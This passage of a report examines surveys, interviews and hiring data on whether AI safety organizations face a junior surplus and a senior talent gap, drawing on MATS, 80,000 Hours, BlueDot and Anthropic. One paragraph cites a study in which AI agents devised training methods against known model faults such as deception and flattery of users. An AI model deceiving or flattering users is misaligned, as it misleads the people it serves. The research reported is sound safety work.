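# Surveys and hiring data on junior and senior talent at AI safety organizations

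## What a senior talent gap is and what data could show it

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to reduce the risks of advanced AI, from criminal misuse to the loss of human control over AI systems. People in the field often say that it attracts many able newcomers but has too few experienced people to lead them. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, made a typical version of this claim in *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which draws on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. According to the post, the field lacks executives and needs more mid-career professionals, and someone who has managed and grown a team of 30 or more could make a big difference even without much direct experience of AI.

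The claim of a senior talent gap is that more people could do junior jobs well than there are junior jobs, and that senior jobs stay unfilled.

A junior surplus and a senior gap can each exist without the other. Suppose a research group advertises two junior jobs and gets fifty capable applicants, then advertises for a team lead and hires a good one within a month. That group has a junior surplus and no senior gap. Or suppose a specialty is so new that only a few dozen people understand it. Both senior and junior jobs in it stay open, and every capable beginner finds work, so it has a senior gap but no junior surplus.

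People tend to treat the two propositions as one because supervision connects them. Junior researchers need supervisors, so an organization with few supervisors has to limit its junior jobs. MATS Research, which interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, explains the shortage of junior openings this way. But junior jobs can also be scarce because money is short, and in that case hiring another senior person would not create any.

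The word "capable" matters in the junior half of the claim because five hundred applications for one job show that many people want it, but not how many could do it. Weronika Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, passes on anecdotal reports that many openings outside research draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. If those reports are right, an employer can receive hundreds of applications and still face a shortage of capable candidates.

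### The employers and the usual route in

Five kinds of employer hire for this work. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own safety teams. MATS Research divides the jobs there into research roles, which test new safety methods, and implementation roles, which need senior software engineers to build those methods into products. Nonprofit research groups include METR, which tests companies' models with their consent. The best-known government body is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Policy groups study how governments should regulate AI, or lobby them to do so. Funders such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) employ grantmakers, who decide which projects get money. Zurek cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world.

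These employers compete for some of the same people on very unequal terms. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* covered organizations that had fewer than 50 staff each and could not match the salaries of large technology companies. Becca Gong Sharp writes in *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions* (2026) that funders with new AI wealth are willing to pay experienced nonprofit staff far more than nonprofits ever could. Many policy jobs require the employee to be in Washington or Brussels, and some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. These restrictions shrink the pool of candidates at every level of experience.

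Researchers usually go from a course to a fellowship to a job. BlueDot, which trains people for AI safety work, offers a free 30-hour introductory course. Fellowships are mentored training programs, usually a few months long, and organizations often hire from them. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, for example, is a fully funded five-month program at a research center in Berkeley, where fellows work on safety projects under expert mentors. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes fellows who spent January to April on supervised research projects in AI governance.

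People outside research have no such established path. In Zurek's view, fellowships mostly select for research skill, so generalists (people in non-research roles such as operations, program management, field-building or chief of staff) often have to rely on personal connections. A hiring round is one organization's process for filling one or more paid jobs. Adding fellowship applicants to the people who enter hiring rounds would overstate how many people employers have turned away, because fellowship applicants have applied for training rather than work.

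### Roles, and what "senior" means

A senior employee can set direction, work without supervision and supervise others, while a junior one needs regular supervision. Few employers or surveyors define either term, and many use years of experience instead.

Three leadership roles are easy to confuse. A team lead manages a group of researchers or engineers and is responsible for its output. A research director, called a research lead at some organizations, chooses which questions an organization or team studies. A research manager supports and organizes researchers' work without necessarily setting its direction. 80,000 Hours points out that former project managers, people managers and executive coaches can do this well without being great researchers. So an organization that cannot find a research director may need someone with years of original research experience, while one that lacks a research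 manager could look for one at an ordinary consulting firm. MATS uses three other categories, none of which is a grade of seniority. Iterators run experiments quickly, Connectors create new research directions, and Amplifiers manage and communicate.

A bigger problem is that "senior" can refer to years worked, the ability to work alone or the ability to supervise. In November 2026, Anthropic advertised a residency for professors in quantitative disciplines, technical founders and staff-level engineers, with pay equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Anthropic pairs every resident with a mentor, sets aside time for self-study and does not ask for a background in machine learning. A physics professor who joined with twenty years of experience, most of it spent supervising doctoral students, would be senior by years worked. But in the first weeks, at least, the professor probably could not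 run an AI safety project alone or supervise anyone else's.

Employers mix these meanings. BlueDot reports that organizations want people with a record of good work, which can come from a long career or "a few impressive projects", so a gifted 25-year-old might qualify. MATS Research uses "senior" in one place for people who can mentor juniors and in another for people who can set an agenda and work autonomously. A strong researcher who works alone and dislikes managing would fill a senior job without giving the organization another supervisor.

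Job advertisements can be just as hard to classify. In its *Control Red Team* posting, which closed in September 2026, the AI Security Institute describes itself as "deliberately open on seniority". It expects every applicant to work autonomously on complex research projects, offers a wider scope to exceptional candidates who have led research teams, and lists five pay levels from £65,000 to £145,000. Someone on the lowest level may have little experience, but would not be junior in the sense of needing regular supervision. In another posting, the institute invites applications from junior, senior, staff and principal research scientists. Counts of postings by level can therefore depend on how the person counting classifies such cases.

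### What people mean by a shortage

In its weakest sense, a "shortage" means that employers say hiring is hard. They may well be right even if they eventually fill every job, for example after eight months of interviews.

A stronger meaning is that jobs stay open. Measuring this requires counting vacancies, the paid jobs that an organization is trying to fill now, rather than job advertisements. But vacancies stay open for many reasons. The UK Department for Education has a separate category, the skill-shortage vacancy, for those that are hard to fill because applicants lack skills, qualifications or experience. In the Scottish Government's *Employer Skills Survey 2024*, 28% of employers explaining their hard-to-fill vacancies blamed a low number of applicants with the required skills, and 19% said that too few people were interested in that type of work. At an AI safety organization, jobs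 could also stay open because the hiring process is slow or the founder rejects every candidate.

A vacancy can also disappear while the talent gap remains, in which case counting open jobs would understate the gap. Zurek describes how this might happen when a leader leaves. The search for a replacement drags on, a researcher takes over out of duty, and the job looks filled from outside.

In the strongest sense, a senior talent gap means that no suitable person will take the job at the pay offered. Economists include pay in their definition of a shortage. *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013), for example, refers to workers willing to work at the prevailing wage and conditions. Pay matters in this field because salaries vary widely. One employer's normal salaries stop at £145,000, while another offers trainees at least $350,000. An employer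 that can't find a suitable engineer at the lower salary may quickly find one at the higher salary.

Some writers describe a shortage without mentioning pay at all. Veronica Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, writes that there are "simply not enough people with the right skills" to staff independent auditors of AI companies at the level a Massachusetts bill would require. She may be right, and the shortage would matter a great deal if the bill passed. But this is a forecast about jobs the law would create, so nobody can check it by counting today's vacancies.

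People can also disagree about what counts as "suitable". Besides skill, many employers want context, meaning knowledge of AI safety's ideas, organizations and disputes. Many also want mission alignment, meaning what the employer judges to be a commitment to reducing risks from AI (the term is unrelated to aligning AI systems). Each extra requirement shrinks the pool. Someone who thinks a head of finance needs deep context will see a shortage where a colleague who would accept any good accountant sees a normal market. 80,000 Hours argued in *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* that the phrase "talent gap" suggests people who cannot get a job lack talent, when they actually lack the specific characteristics the job needs. It recommended naming the particular bottleneck and the skills that would relieve it.

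### Four kinds of evidence

Nearly everything known about the senior talent gap comes from job postings, application counts, surveys and interviews of employers, and reports from recruiters and candidates.

| Kind of source | Direct observations | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Employer surveys and interviews | Opinions of hiring managers, founders and funders about whom they need and which jobs give them trouble | How long jobs stay open and at what pay; the views of rejected applicants; employers whom nobody asked |
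| Job postings | Advertised jobs, with the skills, experience and sometimes the pay on offer | Jobs that go to insiders or personal contacts; whether and when anyone took the job; how many hires one advertisement stands for |
| Application counts | How many people applied to a fellowship or hiring round, and how many got in | How many rejected applicants could have done the work; how many people applied to several places; suitable people who never applied |
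| Recruiter and candidate reports | What happened to particular people: rejections, feedback, offers they refused | How common such cases are; the employer's reasons; candidates who found a job quickly and had no cause to write about it |

Application counts are easy to over-interpret, even though they look like the most solid of these data because they are numbers. Adding up the programs' totals counts five times anyone who applied to five fellowships. A low acceptance rate can occur whether the applicants are mostly excellent or mostly unqualified.

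Employers and candidates can also describe the same event in opposite ways. An employer who turns down forty people may honestly report that nobody suitable applied, while one of the forty may just as honestly believe this was a false rejection, meaning that the employer turned down someone who could have done the job. The employer can't easily find out, because it never sees the rejected candidate at work. Candidates' accounts, in turn, are often imprecise. In the comments under *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a forum post about experienced people trying to enter the field, one reader reported hearing "too rigid and rule-bound" as feedback from several people, but added that none of those conversations had concerned a specific position. Such a complaint may point to a real prejudice, but it cannot show that any particular senior job stayed empty because of it.

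### The May 2026 review and the data nobody has published

The broadest review of this material is Zurek's, published in May 2026. Zurek is a field-builder with a master's degree in applied psychology who was then a fellow in the Astra program. In late April, Zurek collected all the posts and documents that turned up on hiring needs and talent pipelines in AI safety from roughly the previous three years, and excluded those that seemed unreliable, outdated or repetitive. Five unpublished interviews with senior operations professionals and some informal conversations supplied a few of the missing details. The review usefully treats technical research, policy, generalist work, grantmaking and leadership separately, since little can be inferred about one from evidence about another.

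Zurek acknowledges having been around AI safety for only four months at the time, and that many of the available sources were old or doubtful. A more serious weakness, which Zurek also acknowledges, is that a few prolific people supplied most of the material. Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving were the main source for the part on grantmaking, and Ryan Kidd and MATS were the main source for everything else. The 80,000 Hours post is also based on Kidd's views, so its agreement with the review is weaker confirmation than it looks.

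Perhaps the most useful part is a list of information that Zurek wanted to include but could not find. Zurek found almost no public information on what policy and governance organizations need, and little on any foundation except Coefficient Giving. Zurek could not tell whether incubators, the programs that help people start new organizations, struggle to find good founders or have plenty. Zurek also found no data on the supply of leaders, no account of how non-researchers come to run AI safety nonprofits, and no forecasts of how hiring needs will change, for instance as AI models get better at cybersecurity.

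The list also includes a reasonably reliable estimate of how many people worked full-time on AI safety in 2026. The latest good estimate Zurek found was from 2023. The size of the field is needed to judge how serious a shortage is, because twenty unfilled senior jobs would be a crisis in a field with a hundred senior people but routine turnover in a field with two thousand.

Data on how long senior jobs stay open would also be useful. For each search for a team lead or research director, an organization could record when it began looking, when someone accepted, the salary, and any offers that candidates refused.

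## The MATS interviews with technical safety teams in 2024 and 2025

MATS has twice asked employers whom they need. In the winter and spring of 2024, its staff interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and policy experts. Each interview lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS conducted 23 interviews for an update. Zurek and 80,000 Hours both rely heavily on MATS, so any weakness in these two studies affects much of what people now believe about the talent gap.

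MATS promised anonymity to everyone it interviewed in 2024 and published only the views it considered widely shared. Interviewees may have spoken more freely as a result, but readers cannot tell how many organizations reported a given need. Kidd said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast from around the start of 2026, that his team had sought the most senior safety person it could get at every organization it could find that was hiring. The interviews therefore underrepresent organizations that had stopped hiring, perhaps because they had run out of money.

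One person, John Teichman, conducted and analyzed all 23 interviews in the second study. MATS Research describes the result as a synthesis of impressions and not a quantitative study, and rarely reports how many interviewees held a particular view. MATS chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field, and they included AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical research. In both years, MATS also wanted to use the answers to decide whom to train and how.

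### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

MATS used the 2024 interviews to sort researchers into three types. One type, the Iterator, advances an established line of research through quick rounds of experiments. Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast Into AI Safety, told Kidd about a friend's complaint that training so many Iterators was like training paralegals when the field needed lawyers. Kidd disagreed, saying he had been an Iterator himself during his doctorate in quantum physics, when he came up with and tested new hypotheses within theories that other people had established. By this definition, an Iterator can be quite senior.

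A Connector creates new research directions, usually by finding a way to test a theoretical argument about AI risk. One of MATS's examples is Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. When Kidd asked him how to produce more people like him, Shlegeris suggested game theory textbooks, along with evolutionary biology, history and psychology. An Amplifier can follow the research but contributes mainly by managing people and projects. Kidd compares Amplifiers to technical program managers at software companies, who may write little code but must know how engineers work.

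In 2024, MATS ranked the needs of four kinds of employer or funder:

| Where the researchers would work | Needed most | Needed next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical groups with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical groups with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research, according to its funders | Iterators | Connectors |

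The AI companies had a large backlog of experiments and wanted experienced Iterators to work through it. They also required very strong software skills, because a weak programmer can get lost in a large codebase. Groups with fewer than ten people usually had little money, and their founders could handle the management. Groups began to need managers as they approached about 20 people. University researchers also mostly wanted Iterators, though they valued Connectors more than the companies did. MATS left out governance organizations because it had too little data on them.

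The ranking is by type of work, so it does not directly measure a shortage of senior people. The evidence on seniority comes from the interviewees' additional comments. The AI companies asked for experienced Iterators, while the smallest groups wanted some experience but not necessarily a lot. Those small groups needed competent experimenters and the money to pay them, so the 2024 study gives little evidence that they were short of senior people.

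Hardly anyone wanted to hire Connectors. Most small groups had formed around one Connector's idea and were not looking for another Connector. One interviewee complained that there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good. MATS concluded that the field was probably attracting too many inexperienced Connectors who had not refined their ideas or learned to lead.

A reader of the 2024 report objected that asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. This is a serious problem for using the study to judge the supply of research directors, because people who can set a new agenda often start their own organizations, so the demand for them never appears as a vacancy. A co-author replied that MATS had deliberately said little about founders. Kidd has since added that hardly anyone hires Connectors because the good ones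 are already well known and have jobs, often as the head of an organization. If so, the low demand in 2024 shows that few organizations had an opening for a research director, but not whether the field had enough people who could do the job.

### Fifty Iterators and ten managers

In the comments under the 2024 report, a co-author wrote that many interviewees wanted roughly 50 more Iterators, one or two Connectors, and 10 Amplifiers to do the managing. Of those 61 or 62 people, about four in five would be Iterators and about one in six would be Amplifiers.

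The same author estimated that each manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators. By that estimate, the ten managers in the request could supervise 50 to 100 people, so the request includes at least enough managers and possibly twice as many as necessary.

Suppose an organization with no supervision to spare makes this request and finds all 50 Iterators but only two managers. It can employ 10 to 20 of the Iterators. It leaves the other 30 to 40 jobs empty or never advertises them, although capable people would take them. Finding more Iterators would not help, but a third manager would let it hire 5 to 10 more people.

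This employer wants mostly Iterators, by five to one, but a shortage of managers is stopping it from growing. Its answer to an interviewer would therefore depend on whether the question was about how many people of each type it wants or about what limits its growth. MATS had a practical reason to care about the first question, since it had to decide how many people of each type to admit to its program. So its ranking of Iterators above Amplifiers is compatible with a serious shortage of managers.

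The author also estimated that a manager is responsible for about half of the team's output and so is "worth" 2.5 to 5 employees. This holds only if the organization could not have hired the team without the manager and can find the team members afterward. The author added that many organizations promote managers from staff who have been there for more than a year. Promotion reduces the number of managers they need to recruit but takes an experienced person away from research.

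In the 2024 study, the author thought that each research agenda could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators if it were not for limits on management and, "to a lesser extent", funding. This is the closest the study comes to ranking the two constraints. But it is one interviewer's extrapolation from conversations about what people would like, and nobody had budgeted for the jobs.

### The exchange with Anthropic's interpretability team

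A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, disputed the ranking for large AI companies. In April 2024 the team had described managers as "the most important role that we're hiring for right now" and expected a lack of management capacity to limit its growth. The job was hard to fill because the team wanted someone who had worked in research or engineering, had managed people and projects, and was enthusiastic about its research agenda. The team member also thought MATS had underrated research engineers, without whom one of the team's recent papers would have been impossible.

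The team's size helps to explain the disagreement. The team had 17 members and had hired ten people during 2023, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). With 5 to 10 people per manager, a team of 17 needs two to four managers, and hiring ten more people in a year adds a need for one or two. Anthropic could therefore consider managers its most important hire while recruiting five to ten times as many researchers and engineers.

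The MATS author answered similarly and saw no conflict between the comment and the report. The 5-to-10 estimate comes from this reply. The author considered research engineers a kind of Iterator, and predicted that if management became a severe constraint, Anthropic would make the job easier to fill by asking less of each manager. Google DeepMind had already done this by separating people managers from research leads.

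Two years later, the interpretability team no longer had open positions for research managers but was actively hiring research engineers and research scientists, according to Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* (2026), a notice dated April 1. The manager would work with a separate research lead, much as the MATS author had predicted, although the team may already have divided the work this way in 2024. Anthropic asks for at least two to five years of management experience and offers $340,000 to $425,000 a year.

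Anthropic may have recruited managers from outside, promoted its own researchers or given each manager more people. Whichever it did, a shortage that the team expected to limit its growth had eased enough by 2026 for it to stop looking for managers. Few other safety organizations could offer such a salary, so this case is weak evidence of how quickly a nonprofit could solve the same problem.

### Research directors or managers?

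MATS started the 2024 project to investigate a common claim that a lack of research leadership is the field's main bottleneck. It concluded in a footnote that the claim was "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate." The claim applied mostly to mid-sized organizations whose leaders had too little time, and even at those organizations, skill with people often mattered more than deep insight into research. Smaller organizations usually had a founder with a vision or had found senior advisers early, and they had plenty of ideas to work with.

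Several growing organizations had looked for an Amplifier with strong research vision. They found that people with vision and taste tended to be worse at compromise and collaboration, which the job required. They decided to look for good managers who had some familiarity with AI safety and to leave the vision to their existing leaders. So in 2024, these organizations needed team leads and research managers more than they needed research directors.

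Amplifiers should be easier to recruit from outside the field than Iterators or Connectors. According to MATS, the general labor market has a good supply of people with management skills, and safety organizations often hired Amplifiers who had little previous exposure to AI safety. Good Iterators from other fields could need six months or more of extra training, and MATS thought it nearly impossible to hire a Connector from outside who was already prepared for the role. Even so, too few managers were coming from other fields, and too few technical staff were moving into management, to meet demand. MATS suggested recruiting more actively among professionals or teaching management skills to people already committed to AI safety.

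### How a lack of supervisors shuts out juniors

In its 2025 study, MATS Research focused mainly on how a shortage of supervisors affects hiring. Each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before the quality of the work suffers, even when there is money to hire more, and an organization that grows too quickly can overwhelm its supervisors.

An organization that is short of supervisors cannot spend much time training people, so it looks for those who need little supervision. These are usually experienced researchers who can set an agenda, work alone and contribute right away. The shortage therefore also raises demand for senior researchers in jobs that a well-supervised junior could have done.

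A bad hire does more harm when nobody has time to correct the new person's work, so employers want strong evidence about each candidate. They most trust their own experience of working with the person, followed by a recommendation from a colleague whose judgment they know. They give less weight to degrees, interviews and even publications. One complaint about academic references was that "every professor says their students are brilliant."

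Fellowships are useful to employers because they let a known researcher watch a candidate work for months. But some interviewees found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but leave less time for research. Both groups wanted to know how much of a supervisor's time a new hire would need.

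Kidd gave figures that make this account more plausible. He said that some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. MATS had assumed 5 to 10 in 2024. Both companies may be badly short of managers. But they may instead prefer a flat structure, and the 2024 estimate may have been too low for them. In that case, each new manager would make room for more juniors than MATS thought.

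Fast growth increases the need for managers. Kidd said that the alignment science team was tripling every year. If a team of 20 triples in a year and each manager has ten reports, the number of managers it needs rises from two to six. Most of the new managers will have to come from recent hires. According to Kidd, this is why employers ask whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management and could soon take on some of it. A junior applicant who could do the advertised job well may still fail that test.

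Hiring managers told Kidd that they had the money and a clear need, but that applicants were "not at our bar." In light of the 2025 study, this does not mean that the applicants were incapable, since an employer with plenty of supervisors could set a lower bar and train people to reach the higher one. Nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants would have succeeded with training, and MATS did not try to estimate the number.

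The account fits what many employers say, but it rests on their impressions. MATS published no figures on how many people each supervisor had or on how many junior jobs followed when an organization gained a supervisor. It also found an exception in some larger, well-established organizations, which clearly had the capacity to grow but could not because internal rules limited their headcount. Hiring another senior researcher there would not have created junior jobs, and might have filled one of the few open positions.

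This account also leaves out some demand for senior people. AI companies mostly fill their senior implementation roles, which put safety methods into products, with current engineers who know their systems, so outsiders may see little of that demand. In governance, the main shortage was of people with both policy knowledge and direct government experience. Many candidates with strong technical skills did not know which agencies existed or how legislatures make policy, and interviewees thought people learn much of this only by working in government. MATS based these observations on fewer interviews than its findings on technical research.

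### AI tools and the demand for junior researchers

Interviewees in 2025 believed that AI coding tools were helping senior engineers much more than junior ones. Some teams at AI companies reported that their work had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving toward agents that build whole features on their own. An experienced engineer notices when the resulting code is poorly designed and tells the agent how to improve it. Junior engineers often accept the code as it is, and somebody has to rewrite it later.

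The organizations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, or between late 2027 and late 2030. They expected to place more value on strategic judgment, skill in directing AI systems, and research taste (the ability to pick promising questions and plan projects around them). MATS's interviewees associated these same abilities with people who can work without constant guidance.

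Kidd was more hopeful about young people. He thought AI tools would lower the minimum technical skill a researcher needs. Because the tools are so new, someone who has used them constantly may be better with them than an older engineer whose job never required them. The change could help beginners with good judgment and mediocre programming skills but hurt those whose main asset is fast, competent coding.

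The most detailed later evidence comes from Anthropic and covers the whole company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions have made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its use of AI agents has grown. Hiring managers now place more emphasis on autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise and implementation. According to the report's figures, quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), juniors have fallen since early 2025 from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff.

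These figures are shares, and Anthropic tripled in size. If its technical staff also tripled, then for every 100 technical employees at the start, 21 of them junior, there would now be 300, 42 of them junior. The number of juniors would have doubled even though their share fell by a third. The junior share of new hires fell more steeply, and Anthropic would have to hire three times as many technical staff as before to take on the same number of juniors.

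It is also hard to tell how much of the change AI caused. A company that becomes richer and better known can attract more experienced applicants, which would reduce the junior share even without AI agents. Anthropic sells the agents whose effects it describes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), outside researchers quoted in the *Guardian* questioned the motives behind the report and its framing. The report appeared shortly before an expected stock market listing.

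The report also found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. If safety teams are in a similar position, a senior researcher has to choose between checking agents' work and training a junior colleague. AI would then make the supervision bottleneck worse even if junior researchers used the tools as well as senior ones.

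Nobody seems to have published comparable figures over time for safety organizations. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open jobs at eight safety organizations on June 17, 2026, excluding the large AI companies. About four (6%) were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had an explicitly senior title. A count on a single day cannot show a decline, and a lack of supervisors could produce the same result even if AI had no effect.

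Experiments give some idea of which research tasks AI can take over. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise and test training methods to reduce ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and flattery of users. They gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods did better. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

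This result complicates the 2025 forecast, because the agents surpassed experienced people at both proposing methods and carrying them out. Experience may offer less protection than MATS's interviewees assumed, at least where a benchmark can measure whether a method works. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose such problems, and eight hours is a short time for a human researcher. People still had to decide which faults mattered and how to measure them.

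Anthropic is already recruiting for that kind of judgment in its call for professors, founders and senior engineers to join its residency in late 2026. It writes that, as models improve, the most valuable skill in AI research is increasingly choosing an agenda and telling which projects deserve the effort. It expects many senior people from other quantitative fields to have this skill already. MATS was less optimistic in 2024, when it considered Connectors nearly impossible to hire from outside.

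### Did the 2024 findings hold up?

In 2024, MATS presented Iterators as the main need and mentioned the lack of research leadership only in a footnote. In 2025, it opened its report with the shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. The two sets of interviews are too different to establish that the senior gap widened between the reports.

MATS did not publish lists of interviewees, so outsiders cannot tell how many organizations took part in both studies. The second study covered more governance work. It also did not rank needs by organization size, so it cannot show whether groups of 10 to 30 people still put Amplifiers first. The headline findings also cover different subjects, since the footnote was about research leadership in general and the 2025 report was about supervision, which one of the 2024 authors had already named as the main obstacle to hiring more Iterators.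 Much of the apparent change may come from MATS moving this bottleneck from the comments on the 2024 study to the first line of the 2025 report.

Technical teams still wanted Iterators most in late 2025. Few organizations had shown interest in Connectors in 2024, but a majority of the technical organizations in the second study expected them to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments. MATS Research suggested that producing people who can set research agendas might do more good than producing more people to work on existing ones, even though employers were mainly asking for the latter.

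Kidd made a different forecast at about the same time. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Amplifiers would probably be the most wanted type within a year or two, and warned Iterators to develop their management skills. He acknowledged that the forecast depended on his expectations about AI progress. On Into AI Safety, he added that the lab heads he regards as typical Connectors already had more ideas than they could pursue and needed people to carry them out. Neither forecast deserves much confidence. The interviewees in 2024 had not agreed on future needs either.

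Kidd also told Haimes, about 18 months after the first report, that mentorship was still the main bottleneck and that organizations with 10 to 30 staff still needed Amplifiers most. He cited no new data for the second point, which matches the 2024 ranking, so he may have been restating the old finding. Haimes said he had met one or two MATS graduates with excellent technical skills who were weaker at forming hypotheses and testing them rigorously. If that is common, an employer looking for 50 Iterators might not find them among 50 good programmers.

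A reader of the 2025 report asked whether anyone had checked how accurate the 2024 report had proved, since people might train for Connector and Amplifier jobs that never appeared. The author replied that MATS had not specifically assessed this. The author's impression was that the three types were still sound but the emphasis was shifting. The author said AI companies still wanted Iterators, though they admitted that AI would largely replace Iterators' skills within a few years. The companies were now looking for a mixture of Iterator and Connector, or at least for Iterators with "extreme research taste." The author judged the earlier predictions "directionally correct, but subject to change" and proposed revisiting them in two years.

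## Other employer surveys and their disagreement about experience

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours told its newsletter readers in *Survey results*, "You don't need 10+ years or a niche skill set to meaningfully contribute." It based this advice on a survey of 38 AI safety leaders. Someone who read only the MATS interviews might conclude nearly the opposite and decide to spend ten years in another industry before applying to an AI safety organization.

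### Thirty-eight leaders and "1–3 years"

Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, ran the survey with Benjamin Todd a few months before the newsletter. They asked whom the organizations would hire in the coming years, how candidates could prepare, and which qualities were hardest to find. In the newsletter, Barnes described the respondents as people who run top organizations working to make advanced AI go well. The title of a republished version, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), describes them as hiring managers instead. One person may fill both roles at a small nonprofit, but at a larger one, the head knows which leadership searches have taken a long time, while a hiring manager mainly knows the applicants for one team.

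80,000 Hours did not report who responded, the response rate, the question wording or how many people gave each answer, so a need listed in the results could have come from three respondents or from thirty.

The employers had trouble finding great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens with AI context. A chief of staff takes over projects from a chief executive or another leader. Only some of these difficulties have to do with seniority, since a 24-year-old can speak Mandarin or hold a French passport. The list also partly conflicts with the advice that nobody needs a niche skill set. And a quality can be hard to find without being in great demand, because an organization might search for a year for the one Mandarin speaker it needs even if the whole field needs only ten.

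The figure of one to three years comes from advice about how much a candidate must know about AI safety. Several respondents thought that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could provide enough context for someone who was talented or had spent one to three years building a relevant skill, except in technical AI research. The advice therefore does not mean that two years of organizing events would qualify someone to run an organization's operations.

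The other piece of advice, from Barnes, was that one to three years of general policy experience is plenty for someone who wants to have an impact in AI policy. Legal work, contributions to public consultations and "reading lots" all count toward it. This is a standard for entering the field and would be a strange one to use when choosing the head of a policy team.

In 2026, 80,000 Hours put more weight on seniority. In January it argued that mid-career professionals would become more important as organizations delegated work to AI, because someone has to check the output, teach colleagues to use the tools and coordinate teams of people and AI systems. Its career guide, *Scaling organisations making AI go well* (80,000 Hours, 2026), cites two talent surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by an unnamed grantmaker. In both, organizations struggled most to fill senior management and operations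 jobs, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff, director of operations and senior program manager. The guide's example of a top candidate is someone who led operations while an organization grew from a handful of staff to 30 or more, or from 30 to 100 or more.

The guide does not give the date of its survey. If it is the 2025 survey, the reassurance about ten years of experience and the claim that senior managers are the hardest people to hire are based on the same answers. The two are compatible, because someone could join a five-person startup at 23, help it grow to 35 people by 28, and have the experience in the guide's example after five years of work.

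### BlueDot's four kinds of lead

BlueDot spoke with more than ten hiring managers at organizations that do technical research, policy work or communications. The main difficulty they described was finding people who care deeply about AI risk and can "own and lead work independently". BlueDot used their answers to profile four kinds of lead.

An engineering lead makes good design decisions about complex systems, such as databases and large codebases, has shipped high-quality code at a demanding company, and has led and expanded an engineering team. BlueDot describes a version of the job without management duties, for someone who can turn vague requirements into a working system. That engineer should still know how to help a junior colleague with a difficult bug.

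A research lead can take a study from the initial question to publication, has the publications and collaborators of a recognized expert, and asks questions that open new research directions. The role combines the work of a team lead and a research director. Some organizations MATS interviewed had decided to separate those two jobs because so few people were good at both.

The communications lead has made successful content for particular audiences and managed large budgets. The policy lead has worked directly with government, has a strong network there, and has turned complex technical research into memos that officials can use.

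BlueDot warns that the profiles are composites and only illustrative, so perhaps no single organization wanted everything in any of them. It did not report how many of the managers were looking for each kind of lead. BlueDot says it covered only technical research, policy and communications, so the lack of an operations profile is not evidence that operations jobs are easy to fill.

Few people have five or more years of direct AI safety experience, so these employers look for excellent work on similar projects elsewhere. Their willingness to accept a few impressive projects in place of a long career should help engineers most, because employers can read their code, and policy leads less, because a network of responsive officials usually takes years to build.

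BlueDot says the biggest barrier for capable people who want to enter the field is a lack of context, and it offers its own course as the remedy. BlueDot has an interest in this conclusion, but respondents to the 80,000 Hours survey recommended its courses more often than any other program.

Employers may want people who need little help because they can't manage many new staff, or because they have plenty of good applicants to choose from. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why candidates with elite credentials were still failing to find jobs. Barnes replied that many of them lacked the context or the particular skills a job required, and that organizations had limited capacity to manage new staff. Nick answered that an employer with 300 good applicants will naturally choose the one who can deliver fastest with minimal supervision.

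Data on how long the jobs stay open would help distinguish these explanations, because an employer with a surplus of good candidates can set a high bar and still hire quickly, while one facing a shortage keeps searching. BlueDot and 80,000 Hours published no such data.

### Are generalists scarcer than researchers?

In April 2026, staff at Constellation and Kairos, which supports AI safety groups at universities, argued in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* that the worst shortage was outside research. Topaz, agucova and Bates drew on two years of running talent programs, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months, but did not say who the leaders were or what they had asked them. They count founders as generalists, along with operations staff, field-builders (people who recruit, train or support others in the field) and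 the like.

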